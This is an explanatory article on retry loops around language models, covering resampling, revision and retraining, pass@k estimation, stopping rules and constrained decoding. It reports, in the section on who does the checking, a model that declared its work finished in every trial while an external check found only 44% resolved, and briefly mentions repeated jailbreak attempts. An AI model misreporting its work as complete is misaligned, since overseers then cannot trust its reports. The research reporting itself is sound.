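# How resampling until a check passes differs from revision and retraining in language models

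## What is a retry-until-validated loop, and what are the alternatives?

A retry-until-validated loop is a short program that runs around a language model. It requests a complete answer from the model, called an attempt, and submits it to an outside check, called the validator (or "verifier" in many papers). If the attempt passes, the program returns it; otherwise, it requests another, up to some limit. Such loops suit programming especially well because answers are easy to check by running the code and comparing its output with the expected output.

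Asking again can help because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draws depart from the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so repeating a prompt gives nearly the same program. Above zero, the same prompt gives different programs, some of which may be right when others are wrong. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how much this varies for Codex, an early OpenAI model that wrote Python. On three of their example problems, the probability that a single sample passed the tests was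 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

Those tests were unit tests, which call one piece of a program with a fixed input and compare the result with the value the programmer expects. A suite is a collection of such tests, and an attempt normally has to pass all of them.

### Three ways to go on after a failure

Suppose the validator rejects an attempt. The simplest loop throws the attempt away and samples again from the original prompt. This is resampling, or selection:

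```
repeat up to k times:
    attempt = sample(model, prompt)
    if validator accepts attempt: return attempt
```

Revision puts the failure into the next prompt:

```
context = prompt
repeat up to k times:
    attempt = sample(model, context)
    if validator accepts attempt: return attempt
    context = context + attempt + feedback
```

A parameter update changes the model itself. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training sets and that determine its probabilities, and here the results of earlier attempts feed back into them:

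```
repeat for many rounds:
    attempts = sample(model, many prompts)
    results  = validator(attempts)
    model    = train(model, attempts, results)
```

The loops differ in how a failed attempt affects later ones. In resampling, a failed attempt uses up one try but leaves the model's input unchanged, so the tenth attempt has the same input as the first. In revision, a failed attempt adds text that affects later attempts at the same task until the conversation is discarded. In a parameter update, it changes the model's weights, which affects responses to every later prompt, including prompts about other tasks.

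Resampling can run all its attempts at once on separate machines because none depends on another, while a revision loop has to wait for each failure before it can write the next prompt. Resampling is also pointless at temperature zero, whereas revision can still produce a different output because the prompt has changed.

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) splits the field in nearly the same way, into "validator-driven feedback", "reflective feedback" and "parametric adaptation". It describes validator-driven systems as discarding a failed candidate and generating the next one without any information about the failure, and it calls this feedback non-diagnostic. Its boundaries are slightly different, because its reflective group includes methods that sample several lines of reasoning and vote on the answer. These methods carry nothing forward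 from a failure, so they look more like selection.

Real systems also mix the loops. A coding tool might draw five fresh programs, revise the most promising one, and save the successes for a later training run. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) note in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that people freely combine methods that use extra computation at answering time, and that the line between these methods is not always clear. You can still usually check what went into the prompt at a single step.

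### What the feedback can contain

Take a small task: write a Python function `median(xs)`. For a list of odd length the median is the middle value after sorting. For an even length it is the mean of the two middle values. The open-source library simplestatistics documents its own median function with this rule and gives 2.5 as the result for the list 1, 2, 3, 4. A common wrong attempt forgets the even case:

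```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    return s[len(s) // 2]
```

This correctly returns 2 for `median([3,1,2])`. For `median([4,1,3,2])`, the sorted list is 1, 2, 3, 4 and the index is 2. Python counts from zero, so the function returns 3 instead of the correct answer, 2.5.

A validator could report this failure at several levels of detail: a verdict ("failed"), a diagnostic ("returned 3, expected 2.5"), or an explanation ("average the two middle elements when the length is even"). A test suite produces the verdict and the diagnostic automatically because the test contains the expected value. The test doesn't contain the explanation, so a person or another program has to supply it, or the model has to work it out.

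Even in so small a case, a model may not work it out. The mean of 4, 1, 3 and 2 is also 2.5, so a model that gets only the diagnostic could wrongly rewrite the function to return the mean of the whole list, which would pass both this test and the odd-length test above.

Resampling uses only the verdict, and only to decide whether to stop. A revision loop can carry any of the three kinds of feedback, and how much the model has to work with depends heavily on what the validator's author chooses to print. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from TextWorld, a collection of text adventure games. The model proposed to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open, so the second command was invalid. One version of the feedback reported only that this command was not admissible in the current state of the game. Another gave the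 command's position, quoted it, and listed the twelve commands the game would have accepted. This second version is a much richer diagnostic, but it isn't an explanation because it doesn't state that the chest was open. The model has to infer that from the list, which includes closing the chest.

Explanations of a failure can also be written in advance. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), a study of models that write control programs for robots, labels each failure and looks up fixed advice for that label. If the robot failed to secure an object, the next prompt includes an instruction to grasp the object at its centre with the gripper empty. This advice is based on how such grasps usually fail, not on a diagnosis of this one, so it helps to the extent that this failure is typical.

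### Two meanings of "retry"

Programmers say "retry" for both resampling and revision, and the name of a setting often gives no clue which one the software does.

Instructor is a Python library that makes a model's output fit a data structure the programmer has declared, such as a product with a name and a positive price. Its `max_retries` setting controls a form of revision, whereas a retry in network programming usually sends the same request again. According to Instructor's *Retry Mechanisms*, the library captures the validation errors, formats them as feedback, adds them to the prompt and then asks again. The code in Instructor's *Validation and Reasking* appends the model's rejected message to the conversation, followed by a new message that lists the errors and requests a correction.

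The feedback is also often quite good. A typical error message reads "price: ensure this value is greater than 0". When the check is a simple rule about form, stating the rule comes close to explaining the failure, which is not true of the median test. But such a rule doesn't check whether the output matches the input. In one of the library's own examples, the input text gives a pen's price as −5 but the rule requires a positive number, so only outputs that misreport the input can pass.

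Both meanings appear in *Less Is More* (2026), which describes putting a small language model into a mobile app. The app needed words of a set length. At first, it responded to a rejected word by sending the same prompt again. Later, it included the reason for the rejection, for instance that the word had seven letters when the app had asked for five, and the developers saw much better compliance, especially on length. They also found that a model told only that its word was rejected would often produce the same word again, so they added a list of rejected words to the prompt and told the model to avoid them.

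Some designs fall between resampling and revision. The annotation tool in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) rebuilds the base prompt for each retry and appends the validator's feedback, sometimes with a shorter list of permitted labels. Judged by what a failed attempt leaves behind, this is revision, because some text carries over to the next attempt, though less than in Instructor. In the robot study, the "resample" condition repeats the retry prompt without feedback, but that prompt is worded differently from the instruction for the first attempt, so the condition does not exactly repeat the first attempt.

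Papers have started to give resampling and repair separate names. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) explains that after a rejection, the system must either draw a new solution or ask the model to repair the one it has. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that for small code models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, blind resampling solved more problems than any of the loops that showed the model its own failed program. A developer who turns on "retries" without checking which kind they are may therefore get the less effective method.

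### Who does the checking

All of this assumes a validator outside the model, such as a test suite or a proof checker, which accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. A model that rereads its own answer and decides whether it looks right does not qualify, even though the control flow can look identical.

Some validators are borderline cases of an external check. Instructor lets a programmer use a second model call to check a rule such as "don't say objectionable things", and a model then writes the error message too. This counts as external if a separate call makes the judgment, but it differs in kind from running code. Stroebl and colleagues list twenty papers that use verifiers. Eight use what they call an oracle, a check that never accepts a wrong answer, and all eight oracles are proof checkers for mathematics. The other twelve use unit tests, model judges and similar checks,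 which can accept a wrong answer.

Letting the model decide whether it has finished a task is risky. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) reports on 1,750 runs covering 50 tasks and four models. One model submitted its work as finished in all its trials, but an external check found that it had resolved the task in 44% of them.

The best-known experiment on this, now dated, is in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model tries to improve its answer without outside feedback. The model answered a question, was prompted to review its answer and report problems, then answered again. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell further on CommonSenseQA, a set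 of multiple-choice questions, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

The same procedure helped when the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K and GPT-3.5 to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Because the loop ended whenever the answer was right, it could never change a correct answer to a wrong one. Under that rule, even a random second guess on a multiple-choice question can raise the score but not lower it. At least part of the gain is therefore selection, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest comes from the model revising its answer after learning that it was wrong.

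Huang and colleagues found another confound that applies to retry loops generally. In an earlier experiment on writing sentences that must include given concepts, the feedback prompt had described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When they improved the first prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1. The apparent gain from self-correction in the earlier experiment had come mostly from clearer instructions.

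Models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can sometimes correct their own answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models and found that the benefit depended heavily on the task. The clearest gains came on SAT problems, which ask for true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% after reviewing its own answers, and across the five models self-correction removed about two thirds of the errors on average. Review turned a correct SAT answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases.

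Where checking is harder, much of the benefit cancels out. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong. So the result of Huang and colleagues holds in a narrower form. Self-correction works about as well as the model can check its answers, and on SAT the model is in effect running the validator itself. However, Stav and colleagues compare a reviewed answer, which took two or three model calls, with a single first answer, so it remains unclear whether fresh samples at the same cost would have done as well.

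Other recent work still favours outside feedback. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains from both kinds of correction, and steadier gains when the model can consult external resources. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) argues in its review of the field that models cannot reliably fix their own errors without an external signal, and that apparent successes usually had one. The SAT results are hard to reconcile with the strong version of this claim, since the loop used no external signal. The question matters less for most programming tasks, because a computer can run the tests.

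### Where the idea comes from

Generating candidates and testing them is one of the oldest ideas in artificial intelligence. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey submitted in 1960, Minsky observed that if you can check a proposed solution, you can in principle solve the problem by testing every possible answer. In practice this takes far too long. He estimated that a full search would involve about 10^40 move choices in checkers and about 10^120 in chess. To be practical, a search would have to use both the programmer's prior knowledge and the results of earlier trials.

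In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Newell and Simon used the scheme to define what it means to state a problem, which is to specify a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. Their example was the equation AX + B = CX + D. A crude generator produces numbers and substitutes each into the equation until one fits. A better one subtracts CX from both sides, then B, and so on, modifying each expression according to how it still differs from the goal. These methods correspond roughly to resampling and revision, and Newell and Simon clearly considered the second more intelligent. Their judgment doesn't transfer cleanly to language models, because training has already made plausible programs far more likely than random text, so a fresh sample can be a good guess.

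Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems they wrote by hand, with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. A single sample from Codex solved 28.8% of the problems. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed for 70.2%. Their paper popularised the measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts passes. They sampled repeatedly to approximate how real programmers try different approaches and fix bugs, so resampling entered the field as a substitute for revision. The 70.2% figure is conditional on using the same tests to pick out the successful sample and to grade it.

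AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for programming contests, generated up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++ (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). It varied the topic tags and difficulty ratings in its prompts at random, never in response to a failure. It then ran each program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of them but could still leave tens of thousands. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. The system ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, grouped those that behaved alike, and submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group, up to a limit of ten. Hidden tests decided the result. In simulated entries to ten contests with more than 5,000 participants each, AlphaCode ranked on average within the top 54.3%.

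The human contestants worked under similar rules. After submitting a program, they learned whether it had passed, though not necessarily why it had failed. Before submitting, they typically ran the program on the example tests, debugged it, and ran it again. AlphaCode never repaired a program and instead sampled more of them.

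## What does resampling until a pass produce, and how many tries does it take?

Every program that AlphaCode submitted was one its model could have written on the first try. The same is true of the outputs of any resampling loop. Elementary probability gives the exact relation between how likely the model is to write an output and how likely the loop is to return it.

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model produces attempt y from prompt x. Let V(y) equal 1 if the validator accepts y and 0 if not. The probability p that a single attempt passes is the sum of π(y|x) over all y with V(y) = 1.

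The loop returns y on its first try with probability π(y|x)V(y). It can return y on the second try only if the first one failed, which happens with probability 1 − p, so this route adds (1 − p)π(y|x)V(y). The third try adds (1 − p)²π(y|x)V(y), and so on. The factors 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … add up to 1/p, so overall the loop returns y with probability

```
q(y|x) = π(y|x) V(y) / p
```

Resampling until a pass removes the failing attempts from the model's distribution and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they sum to 1. If the number of tries is limited, the loop sometimes returns nothing, but any output it does return still follows this distribution.

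Suppose, using invented numbers, that on the median task the model writes a correct function that averages the two middle values 15% of the time and a correct function that calls Python's statistics module 5% of the time. Another 60% of the time its function omits the even case, and the other 20% of the time its function returns the mean of the whole list. If the tests reject both wrong versions, p is 0.2, and the loop returns the first correct function 75% of the time and the second 25%. The odds between them are 3 to 1, the same as before the tests. So if most of a model's correct programs are hard to read, most of the programs the loop returns will be too. V depends only on whether a program passes, so a wrong program that passes the tests also keeps its odds relative to the other passing programs.

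An output with probability zero under π has probability zero under q, however long the loop runs. A language model gives every token at least some probability, so this excludes little unless the sampling software removes the least likely tokens, as it often does. For Codex, Chen and colleagues kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability at each step, so the loop could never produce a program that needed a token outside that set. An output with one chance in a billion per attempt is possible, but it would take a billion attempts on average, which is rarely practical.

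Resampling also doesn't change the model. After 200 failures and a success on one task, the model's chance of passing the next task is unchanged, unless a developer then trains it on the attempts that passed.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/π) over outputs drawn from q, is a standard measure of how far q has moved from π. Every output the loop can return has q/π = 1/p, so the divergence is ln(1/p). At p = 0.2 this is 1.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or about 2.3 bits.

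If their outputs always pass, revision and retraining can stay as close to the original model as resampling does, but no closer. For any distribution r over passing outputs, the divergence from π equals the divergence from q plus ln(1/p), and the divergence from q is never negative. Staying close preserves both the strengths and the flaws of the model's passing answers, so whether it is good depends on the model.

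### The law of tries

If each try passes with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one pass within k tries is

```
1 − (1 − p)^k
```

Without a limit, the mean number of tries is 1/p. To see why, call the mean E. The loop makes one try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and the loop starts over, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

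At p = 0.2 the mean is 5 tries, but the mean is a poor guide for setting the limit because a third of runs will still have no success after 5 tries. A 90% chance of success takes 11 tries. The table also includes the three Codex problems from the previous section.

| Chance that one try passes | Mean number of tries | Tries needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 11 |
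| 0.17 | 5.9 | 13 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 460 |

For small p, the last column is about 2.3 times the middle one.

The formula requires the tries to be independent. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) assume fresh draws with a fixed chance of success on each problem, which they note excludes self-reflection and code repair guided by execution feedback. In a revision loop, the chance of success, p, can rise or fall after each failure.

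In the extreme case of temperature zero (greedy decoding), π puts all its weight on a single program, so p is either 0 or 1 and a hundred tries give the same result as one.

The best temperature above zero depends on how many tries the loop will make. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for one try and 0.8 for 100 tries. A higher temperature makes each attempt less reliable but the attempts more varied, which helps when only one has to pass. Someone who raises the retry limit should probably raise the temperature too.

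The amount of work also depends on where the validator is placed. Suppose a job has eight steps, each of which succeeds 70% of the time once the earlier ones are right. If the only check comes at the end, a run passes with probability 0.7^8, or about 6%, so getting a pass takes about 17 full runs on average, or about 139 steps. If each step is checked and resampled alone until it passes, the average is 8/0.7, or about 11 steps.

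### Estimating pass@k

Estimating pass@k by putting each task's measured pass rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a result that is too low on average. Suppose a task's true pass rate p is 0.5 and you make two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75. A quarter of the time neither attempt passes, and the formula gives 0. Half the time one passes, so the measured rate is 0.5 and the formula gives 0.75. A quarter of the time both pass, and the formula gives 1. These estimates average 0.625.

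Chen and colleagues avoid this bias by generating n attempts per task, with n at least as large as k, and counting the number c that pass. Their estimate for the task is

```
1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no pass. Each group is a fair sample of k independent attempts, so the average over groups is right on average. In the example, the estimate is 0 when neither attempt passes and 1 otherwise, which averages to 0.75. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per task for values of k up to 100, and then averaged over tasks.

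### Why the average pass rate misleads

Pass@k for a set of tasks is the average of each task's pass@k. Computing it from the tasks' average pass rate instead can give a very different answer.

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. Ten tries per task solve 99.9% of the first half and 9.6% of the second, so pass@10 is about 55%. Using the average pass rate of 0.255 instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.255)^10, or about 95%. The error is even larger for the number of tries needed to solve 90% of the tasks. The average rate gives 8, but the correct number is 161.

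Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that if tasks differ in difficulty, the formula based on the average rate overstates pass@k for every k above 1. Intuitively, a second success on an easy task adds nothing to pass@k and can't count towards a hard task. They also show that coverage, the share of tasks with at least one passing attempt, rises towards a ceiling equal to the share of tasks where p is above zero.

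In the best-known study of repeated sampling, *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 independent attempts per problem from models that are now old. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real GitHub bug reports with tests for the fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with a single attempt. In each attempt, the model navigated and edited the code over a whole session, with no information about the other attempts.

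This large gain made cheap models look much more useful. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39. Yet if all the issues had been equally hard, a 15.9% pass rate would have been enough to solve nearly every issue long before the 250th attempt. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems over 10,000 attempts, but its average rate would have predicted about 86% if those problems had been equally hard. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the contest problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

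Brown and colleagues also tested methods for choosing an answer without a validator. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. But majority voting and a learned scoring model often failed to select a correct answer from those attempts, and the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

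### Where the power laws come from

Brown and colleagues found that, for many of their models and tasks, the negative logarithm of coverage fell roughly as a power of the number of attempts, k^(−b). Llama-3-8B-Instruct did not follow this pattern on formal mathematics proofs. Where the pattern does hold, it is puzzling, because under the law of tries the chance of still having no pass falls exponentially, which is much faster than any power law.

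Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) resolved this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* by plotting the Pythia models' results on 128 MATH problems one problem at a time. Each curve did fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average, because the tasks that remain unsolved after many attempts are increasingly the ones with a very small p.

In the simplest case, p, the chance that a try passes, is spread evenly across tasks between 0 and 1. The share of tasks still unsolved after k tries is then the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Ten tries leave 9.1% of tasks unsolved, and a hundred leave 1.0%. This share falls only roughly as 1/k, even though each task's chance of remaining unsolved falls exponentially with k.

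Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. A power law with exponent b appears if the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only if it does. With b = 1, the density is flat, as in the even spread. With b = 0.5, hard tasks are concentrated near p = 0, and halving the number of unsolved tasks takes four times as many tries.

An exception supports their account. When attackers repeatedly try to jailbreak a model, meaning to get it to comply with a harmful request, their average failure rate also tends to fall as a power law in the number of attempts. But with Llama 3 8B Instruct, it fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the fall.

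Kazdan and colleagues use such a curve to forecast what thousands of attempts would achieve. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to the spread of p across tasks. They report better predictions than earlier methods, partly because they use more of their attempts on the hardest tasks.

Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, show that such a forecast depends on assumptions as well as data. With n attempts per task, counting how many tasks had 0, 1, 2 and so on up to n successes does not in general determine pass@k for k above n, even with unlimited tasks. A task with a 0.001 chance of passing on each try and a task with a 0.0001 chance will both nearly always give 0 passes out of 16. After 1,000 tries, the first has a 63% chance of at least one pass and the second less than 10%. Using the data that Brown and colleagues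 released, Singh and Singh calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be consistent with the results of 16 attempts per task. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. A fitted curve gives one value in that range, determined by the shape that the forecaster assumed. Narrowing the range requires more attempts per task rather than more tasks.

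### What current models show

Models have improved a lot since *Large Language Monkeys*, but their pass rates still vary widely across tasks in three benchmarks from 2026. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave coding agents 69 programming jobs of 5 to 15 steps each and counted a job as solved only if every step passed. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested models on 507 office tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, in the Thinkingbox environment. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) reports five trials of Claude Opus 4.6 on each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The last column of the table applies the law of tries to the average pass rate.

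| Model and benchmark | Tries | Average pass rate | Solved at least once | Prediction from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Multi-step SWE | 4 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Multi-step SWE | 4 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 54% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Multi-step SWE | 4 | 10.1% | 27.5% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 5 | 62.2% | 78.7% | 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Thinkingbox | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | over 99.9% |
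| Kimi-K3, Thinkingbox | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | over 99.9% |

On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are practically tied on a single try. But GPT-6 Astra passed 231 of the tasks on all 20 tries and 147 on none, so retrying could make a difference on only about a quarter of the tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 68 every time and 31 never, so its results varied on 80% of the tasks. Kimi-K3 is clearly the better choice with a validator and a budget for retries, though GPT-6 Astra is at least more predictable if there is no validator. This difference doesn't appear on a leaderboard that shows only average pass rates. The same thing happens on a smaller scale in Multi-step SWE, where Gemini 4 Argon passes much less often than Claude Fable 5.1 but solves more of the jobs within four tries.

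The Thinkingbox experiment also depended on software that reset the databases to their original state before each attempt, so a failed attempt left nothing behind. Real offices have no such reset, and an agent that has refunded the wrong customer can't fix the mistake just by drawing a new sample. Resampling works for code because a wrong program does no harm until somebody runs it outside the test environment.

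It is difficult to know how hard the remaining tasks are. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, drew 2,048 answers from the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model solved 29 of them at least once. They note that a success they never observed may be rare rather than impossible. If a model had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each try, there would still be a 13% chance that all 2,048 tries failed.

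Their main experiment shows that a model can keep most of its coverage while needing far more attempts to reach it. They removed some of the model's "experts", which are blocks of weights that it uses for only some tokens, and measured how many attempts it took to reach 90% of the original model's coverage on the AIME. The full model needed 20 attempts, and with half the experts gone it needed 22. With 80% gone it needed 1,319, and about 60 times as many generated tokens. Given all 2,048 attempts, the model with 80% removed still solved 27 of the problems, including one that the full model had missed. The two models would therefore look similar on a chart of coverage at 2,048 attempts, even though the damaged one needs far more computation.

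### When to stop

In practice you don't know p, so each failure is evidence that it is low. If you did know p, the next try would be as likely to pass as the first, no matter how many had failed.

Suppose that before the first try you consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n, so after n failures the plausibility of each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)^n. The expected chance that the next try passes is then

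```
∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)
```

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. Before any tries this gives 1/2. After 8 failures it gives 10%, after 18 it gives 5%, and after 98 it gives 1%.

If a solved task is worth 20 times what one attempt costs, the next try breaks even when its chance of passing is 1 in 20. That happens after 18 failures, which is the point to stop. The chance only falls with more failures, so if the next try isn't worth making, no later one will be.

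The number of tries needs a cap. Under the same assumption, the chance of needing more than n tries is 1/(n + 1). These chances shrink so slowly that their sum, which equals the mean number of tries, is infinite. Without a cap, the loop would eventually reach a task that used up the whole budget.

Assuming an even spread is probably too optimistic for most benchmarks, where tasks cluster near the extremes. In the example with half the tasks at 0.5 and half at 0.01, a task that has failed five times in a row is almost certainly one of the hard ones, and its chance of passing on the next try is 2.6%. The rule would give 14%. A developer with logs from past tasks can do better by fitting a beta distribution to them, as Kazdan and colleagues do. With parameters α and β, the expected chance of passing after n failures is α/(α + β + n), and the even spread is the case where both parameters are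 1. Wrong answers that pass the check are a reason to stop even sooner. Stroebl and colleagues find that they can make a low limit on attempts best even when the compute used is ignored.

### Blocking invalid tokens instead

When the check concerns only form, such as whether the output is valid JSON (a common data format), constrained decoding is an alternative to throwing away whole attempts. At each step, the software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. Every attempt that finishes is valid, so the loop needs only one try.

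The drawback of constrained decoding is that its outputs no longer follow q, the distribution that resampling produces. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits. The rule allows 00000 and any string that begins with 1, which makes 17 valid strings. Suppose the model gives all 32 strings the same probability. Resampling then returns each valid string with probability 1/17 and takes 32/17, or about 1.9, tries on average. With constrained decoding, the first digit is 0 half the time, since both digits are allowed. After a 0, only more zeros are valid, so 00000 comes out with probability 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings with probability 1/32.

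The error arises because blocking depends only on whether a valid ending exists, not on how likely the model is to reach one. We can correct it by multiplying each token's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from there, would produce a valid output. That chance is 1/16 after a first digit of 0 and 1 after a first digit of 1. The weights for the first digit become 1/32 and 16/32, which scale up to the correct probabilities of 1/17 and 16/17.

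For a real grammar and a real model, nobody can calculate these chances exactly. ASAp, a 2024 method and the first for what its inventors named grammar-aligned decoding, estimates them as it samples. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) explains that ASAp's estimates start too high and are lowered each time a sample runs into an invalid prefix. That paper's own method starts from complete valid outputs and repeatedly regenerates them from some point onwards. A third approach keeps a population of partial outputs and periodically resamples from it. Princis et al. (2025) write in *TreeCoder* that all three converge on the correct distribution but take different amounts of time and memory.

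*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) orders these methods by how far they go back after an error. Constrained decoding goes back one token, which is fast but causes the most distortion. ASAp goes back to the beginning. The paper's own method goes back a random distance, usually to a recent point where the model was uncertain, which is faster than ASAp but causes some distortion.

None of this can replace resampling against unit tests. A parser can reject a program at the first misplaced bracket, but a test suite can only run on a complete program. To steer the model token by token towards a correct median function, the software would have to calculate, after every token, the probability that the finished program would pass. The only general way to estimate that probability is to complete the program many times from that token and run the results.

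Developers can still combine the two by blocking tokens to guarantee the syntax and then resampling until the tests pass. The loop then samples from the distribution that blocking has distorted, so it doesn't remove the distortion. If a test accepted only 00000 and 10000 from the binary strings, the combined loop would return 00000 sixteen times as often, although the model gives both strings the same probability.

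## What changes when the failed attempt stays in the prompt?

Unlike resampling, revision changes the distribution of attempts after every failure, because the model computes its probabilities from all the text in the prompt. If x is the task, y₁ the first attempt and f₁ the feedback on it, the second attempt comes from

```
π(y | x, y₁, f₁)
```

and the third from π(y | x, y₁, f₁, y₂, f₂).

Suppose the first attempt at the median task is the program that omits the even case. The loop runs the tests, then sends the model the task, the failed program and the line "median([4,1,3,2]) returned 3, expected 2.5". A good second attempt would keep the sorting and add a branch that averages the two middle values when the length is even. A program that the model would almost never write from the task alone can become likely once the prompt contains the failure, which is the main reason to revise rather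 than resample. Revision can also change the odds between correct programs. Under resampling, the function that averages the middle values stayed three times as likely as the one that calls Python's statistics module. Revision probably favours the averaging function more strongly, because the failed program already sorts the list and needs only a small edit.

But the failed program also gives the model something to copy. Let s be the chance that the next attempt repeats the mistake, and r the chance that an attempt without that mistake passes. The next attempt passes with probability (1 − s)r. With the invented numbers from the previous section, a fresh attempt forgets the even case 60% of the time and half of the other attempts are correct, so the chance of passing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. If the feedback raises r to 0.9 and lowers s to 0.3, the chance rises to 0.63. If r rises to 0.9 but copying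 raises s to 0.8, the chance is 0.18, slightly lower than for a fresh attempt.

Three methods from 2023 established the pattern of putting information about a failed attempt in the prompt. In Self-Refine, a model alternates between criticising and rewriting its own answer, without an outside validator. In Reflexion, the model writes a short lesson after a failed trial, and the next trial's prompt includes that lesson. In Self-Debug, the model repairs its code using the results of running it. All three assume that the failure gives the model useful information. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that practitioners likewise argue for leaving failed actions in the prompt, since a model that sees the evidence should stop repeating them. They also do it to save computation, because if a loop only adds text at the end, the computer can reuse its earlier work on the start of the prompt.

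### Copying in very small models

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether the record of a failure really does make a model less likely to repeat it. Most of the experiments used tool calls, which are short commands that a model writes and other software executes. In one of them the correct call was `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`, and the failing call had `contact_name` in place of `name`. Write C for the prompt before the attempt, a for the failed call and o for the error message. The corrective gain is

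```
G = ln π(a | C) − ln π(a | C, a, o)
```

G is positive if the record makes the failed call less likely, as intended, and negative if it makes the call more likely.

With the failed call in the prompt, all six models tested became more likely to repeat it. Its log-probability rose by 17.4 nats on average, or about 1 nat per token, which makes each token roughly 2.8 times as likely. Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's share of the four calls' combined probability rose from 6% before the failure to 54% after it. At temperature zero, the models never wrote the failed call before the failure, but they reproduced it exactly in 19% of cases afterwards. That rate ranged from 43% for the smallest model to zero for two of the others.

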